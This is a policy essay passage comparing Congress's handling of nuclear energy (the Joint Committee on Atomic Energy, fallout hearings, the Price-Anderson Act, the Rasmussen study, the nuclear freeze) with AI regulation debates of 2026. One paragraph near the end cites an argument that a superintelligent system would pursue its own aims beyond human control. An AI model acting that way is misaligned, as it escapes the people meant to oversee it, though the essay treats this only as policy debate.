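The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine House members, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. Unlike other joint committees, which could only study a subject, it could write bills and send them to the floor of both chambers, and it had sole jurisdiction over atomic energy. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secrets that other members of Congress could not see. From 1954 the AEC also needed the committee's approval before requesting money to build new plants.

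The committee took its work seriously from the start. Early in 1947 it held 25 days of hearings on Truman's nominees to run the AEC, going by the dates listed in Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. Its members stayed for many years, visited the laboratories and hired specialist staff. An atomic energy bill could not have been referred to seven committees, as the American Leadership in AI Act was in 2026.

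A dispute over a reactor near Detroit suggests that this expertise improved oversight. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers doubted that anyone had shown the design to be safe, but the AEC let construction begin and kept their report from the public. Clinton Anderson, the Democratic senator who chaired the Joint Committee, knew enough to see why this mattered and was furious. The following year Congress passed provisions from his committee that made such reports public and required a hearing before the AEC licensed a reactor. The reactor partly melted in 1966 but did not seriously contaminate the surrounding area.

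Critics saw the committee as a promoter of the technology it was supposed to oversee. It wrote the 1954 law that allowed private companies to own reactors and required the AEC to both promote and regulate the industry. Two years later, two committee members proposed that the government build several large power reactors itself, because they thought the AEC and private companies were moving too slowly. The Senate passed their bill, but the House rejected it. McMahon, as chairman, had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Members of Congress outside the committee could not easily object, because they lacked access to the secret information and had no committee of their own through which to request it.

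The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was both knowledgeable about atomic energy and inclined to favor it, for the same reason. Members who spent years on the subject became hard to mislead, but the members who wanted to do so mostly thought atomic energy had a great future. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission so that one agency no longer both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee.

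Supporters of a select committee on AI face the same problem. Some of the members who take artificial general intelligence seriously mainly want to beat China to it. If party leaders filled a powerful AI committee with members who know and care about the subject, some of them would want to speed up AI development. If the committee shared its jurisdiction with sceptical colleagues, it would act more slowly, but others could check its work.

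### Four later warnings

Nuclear danger returned to Congress several times after 1946. The table shows how long each warning took to produce a response.

| Danger | What prompted Congress | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | The Bravo hydrogen bomb test, March 1954 | 3 years to the first long hearings, 9½ years to the treaty vote | Ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones |
| Reactor accidents | Insurers' refusal to cover the full risk | 3 years from the law allowing private reactors | Limit on liability; public safety reports |
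| The arms race | A citizens' campaign that began in 1980 | 2 years to the first House vote, 3 years to passage | Non-binding House resolution, which the Senate rejected |
| Nuclear winter | A scientific study, announced in October 1983 | About 8 months to hearings | A report from the Pentagon |

### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what its designers had predicted. It exploded close to the surface, the case Millikin had asked Groves about in 1945. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

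The AEC waited until February 1955 to publish a detailed account of the fallout. In 1957 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, held several days of public hearings with scientists from both sides of the dispute, and it held more in 1959. By then tests had spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, into milk across the United States.

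The witnesses largely agreed about how much radiation people were receiving, but not about what it would do. Some thought a small enough dose was harmless, while others thought any dose added a little to the risk of cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that fallout gave each person a 1-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Nobody would notice a risk that small in her own life, but among the 2.8 billion people then alive it would mean 28,000 deaths. If small doses were harmless, there would be none. The hearings could not settle this, but they gave members and journalists both cases in public, which the AEC had not done.

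The nuclear test ban treaty came much later. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 and resumed in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and they then agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* counts limits on testing as one of the two clearest examples of scientists' influence on nuclear policy.

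Fallout was reaching people every day, and scientists could measure it in milk, so it was not a low-probability danger. The treaty ended most of it but allowed underground tests to continue, and both countries kept developing weapons. Congress had dealt with the part of the nuclear danger that parents could see evidence of, but the much larger danger of nuclear war remained.

### Reactor accidents

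An accident at a nuclear power station is the closest match in this history to an unlikely technological disaster. Congress first dealt with the risk in 1957, under pressure from business, before any American nuclear power station had harmed the public. Insurance companies together offered at most $60 million of cover for each reactor, and manufacturers threatened to leave the industry if an accident could bankrupt them.

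The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission how bad a reactor accident could be. The Commission's March 1957 report, WASH-740, described a severe accident at a large reactor 30 miles from a city. In the worst case, it would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Many experts would not estimate the probability of such an accident. Those who did gave figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each reactor.

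At the higher probability, the expected loss is 3,400 ÷ 100,000, or 0.034 deaths a year for each reactor, which is one death every 29 years. At the lower probability, it is one death every 294,000 years. The highest estimate is ten thousand times the lowest, the same ratio as between Evan Hubinger's and Yann LeCun's estimates of annual deaths from AI. Congress legislated on nuclear power despite disagreement on this scale, passing the Price–Anderson Act that September.

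The act added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of private cover and capped total liability for a single accident at $560 million, 8% of the $7 billion worst case in WASH-740. Supporters argued that victims would at least receive something, since a power company would go bankrupt before it could pay $7 billion. Opponents replied that a company has less reason to be careful if others will bear most of the loss. Both points are sound, but the act's main purpose was to let the industry grow. The same law included the reactor safety provisions that followed the dispute near Detroit.

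The AEC updated WASH-740 in the mid-1960s, when companies were planning much larger reactors. The new worst-case estimate was about 45,000 deaths, and the AEC kept the results from the public until 1973. By then it had commissioned a different kind of study, which appeared in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work.

WASH-740 had assumed that a severe accident happened and calculated the damage. Rasmussen's team worked out how one could start.

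1. They listed events that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe.
2. For each event, they traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed.
3. They estimated how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and multiplied the probabilities along each path.
4. They added up all the paths that ended with the reactor core melting.

The total chance of a meltdown was about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. With 100 reactors, that is a 0.5% chance of a meltdown each year and 14% over thirty years. Most meltdowns would kill few people. According to the study's summary, an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

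That comparison did not last long. In 1978 a panel of scientists reviewed the study for the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, praising its method but finding that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and its operators misread their instruments. The study's detailed analysis proved more useful than its reassuring estimate of overall risk, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk.

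The five-step calculation for extinction from AI also multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen. Rasmussen had records of how often valves fail, but no similar records exist for superintelligence. If his study is a guide, such a calculation may be more useful for showing which step to guard against than for giving Congress a probability to quote.

Congress dealt with reactor accidents before the first disaster because a well-organised industry could not proceed without a law. Anderson's committee used that opportunity to obtain safety rules as well, which is the reverse of the usual worry about lobbying. AI companies may be in a similar position, since several want federal rules to replace those of the states. The FRONTIER Act attempts this kind of bargain. The Price–Anderson Act also shows how much companies may gain from such a bargain.

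### The freeze and nuclear winter

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* describes how the idea spread. That year 59% of voters approved the proposal in three western Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan also won. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York to support a freeze.

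Forsberg kept the freeze proposal simple because she thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked only one side to disarm. Catholic bishops, trade unions and retired admirals could all support a freeze without agreeing on much else.

Congress responded quickly but not very firmly to a movement of that size. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. After Democrats gained seats that November, the House passed a heavily amended version in May 1983, by 278 to 149. The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. In October the Senate rejected a freeze by 58 to 40.

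Supporters say the campaign helped push Reagan towards the arms control treaty he signed in 1987. They may be right, but the Soviet Union had a new leader by then, and the two influences are hard to separate. The votes do show that members could satisfy a popular movement with a resolution and then fund the weapons it opposed.

In the week the Senate rejected the freeze, a group of scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan announced that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block so much sunlight that crops would fail around the world. Nobody had observed such a "nuclear winter". The evidence was a computer model and some comparisons with volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars.

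Committees held hearings on nuclear winter from the summer of 1984, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on it. In its March 1985 report, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter might occur but proposed no change in policy. Other scientists soon calculated that the cooling would probably be milder than first estimated. Supporters of existing policy saw nuclear winter as one more reason to deter a war, while opponents saw it as a reason to cut the number of weapons, so members could accept the finding without changing their minds about anything else.

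### A danger that nobody has seen

Politicians and executives use the nuclear comparison to support opposite policies. In 2024 an official commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. When asked how to regulate AI, Sam Altman often refers to the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, according to Foreign Affairs' *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*.

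Foreign Affairs, which is sceptical of the comparison, points out that AI has had no moment like Hiroshima. The AI incidents of 2026 worried Washington, but they did no large-scale harm, people dispute what they mean, and they are remote from most voters' lives. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the government on AI risk, expect this to change. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they imagine an accident that cuts off electricity to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. They expect the American and Chinese leaders to agree on a slowdown only after something like that.

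The fast action of 1945–46 is therefore a poor guide to what Congress will do about AI before a disaster. Reactor accidents and nuclear winter are better guides, since nobody had seen those dangers either. Congress responded to the risk of reactor accidents by passing a law that mainly suited the industry, and to nuclear winter by asking for a report.

The danger itself also differs. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a nuclear weapon is a tool that people control, while a superintelligent system would pursue its own aims. If so, some safeguards that have worked for nuclear weapons would not carry over. Governments have avoided nuclear war partly because each fears retaliation, and an AI system might have nothing comparable to fear. But a country that built such a system first could not rely on using it against its rival, so governments that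 believed this would have one less reason to race.

### Private companies and a rival state

In 1946 the government owned every American bomb and the factories that made them, and the Atomic Energy Act gave it ownership of the material as well, so Congress could shape the programme through its budget. After 1954, when companies could own reactors too, Congress spent more of its effort on helping them. Private companies build AI, faster than governments have been able to regulate it, so Congress has to restrict businesses that can lobby and sue. War on the Rocks also compares a president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons with a company head's power to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. In both cases national leaders and members of the public have worried about one person holding so much power. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's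 authority to launch nuclear weapons first.

Foreign Affairs also argues that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that favours a pause, replies that the supply of AI chips has bottlenecks too. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Training a model well beyond the current best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be difficult to hide. But they admit that how long a pause could last would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Uranium does not become easier to enrich every year as AI models become easier to train, so nuclear inspectors still have the advantage.

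The Soviet Union's effect on nuclear debate in Congress changed over time. In 1945 the United States had no nuclear rival, and Congress could debate civilian control without much fear of falling behind. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the Joint Committee pressed for bigger weapons. By 1963 the Soviet Union had its own reasons to sign a test ban treaty. Members who mention China when they oppose AI regulation resemble the Congress of 1949 more than that of 1945 or 1963.

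A treaty would also have to work. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American military protection, rather than the treaty, with persuading other countries not to build their own. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and there are nine today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much. Holding the number to nine was a large achievement, but a similar result with superintelligence would be little comfort if one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

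The Harris brothers think an AI treaty would fail in the Senate, which needs a two-thirds majority to approve one. But in 1963 the Senate approved a nuclear test ban treaty with the Soviet Union, a hostile power, after nearly a decade of public concern about a harm that scientists could measure.

### Experts and public fear

The atomic scientists disagreed about the May–Johnson bill, but none of them doubted that the bomb worked or that other countries could build one. AI researchers disagree about whether the danger exists, so their dispute is more like the ones over low doses of radiation and nuclear winter, in which members of Congress could find a respectable expert to support either position.

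The scientists' campaign has a close parallel in AI. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi printed the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it asks governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Like the physicists of 1945, the signatories have inside knowledge of the technology, but they had no bill to defeat, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. The physicists took about eight weeks to turn the president against a bill that had already had a hearing. Persuading Congress to create something new usually takes longer than stopping a bad bill.

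Public fear of the bomb was already strong in November 1945, when Senator Richard Russell told Groves that thousands of people were "living in tremendous fear" of atomic energy. Americans had seen photographs of ruined cities, and in the 1950s schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks. Many people say AI is developing too fast, but they don't share one picture of what might go wrong, and some are worried about jobs or electricity bills. Even intense, specific fear may lead to no more than a non-binding vote, as it did with the nuclear freeze.

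### How far the comparison holds

The case for the comparison is that Congress learned enough about nuclear energy to legislate on it. Senators who had never heard of fission learned enough in a few months to challenge the general who had run the bomb project, and they rejected the president's first bill. Congress then created a committee that followed the subject for thirty years. A lack of technical knowledge therefore doesn't excuse a failure to legislate on AI, particularly as members can now find most of the arguments in public.

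The case against the comparison with AI is that Congress mostly acted on nuclear danger after at least 110,000 people had died, and the technology was one that the government owned and whose power nobody doubted. Where those conditions were missing, Congress took longer or did less. If nuclear history is any guide to AI, we can expect hearings, reports and perhaps a bargain with the industry before a disaster, and much faster action after one. This prediction rests on five episodes from one country, several of which overlapped.

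A new campaign will test part of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. According to AP, the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign in the first week of December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze and with a budget of at least a million dollars. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The original campaign suggests that a simple demand can win over voters in both parties within two or three years. But Forsberg asked both superpowers to stop together, which gave her supporters an answer when opponents accused them of helping the Soviet Union. Supporters of an AI freeze will need a similar answer if opponents accuse them of helping China.
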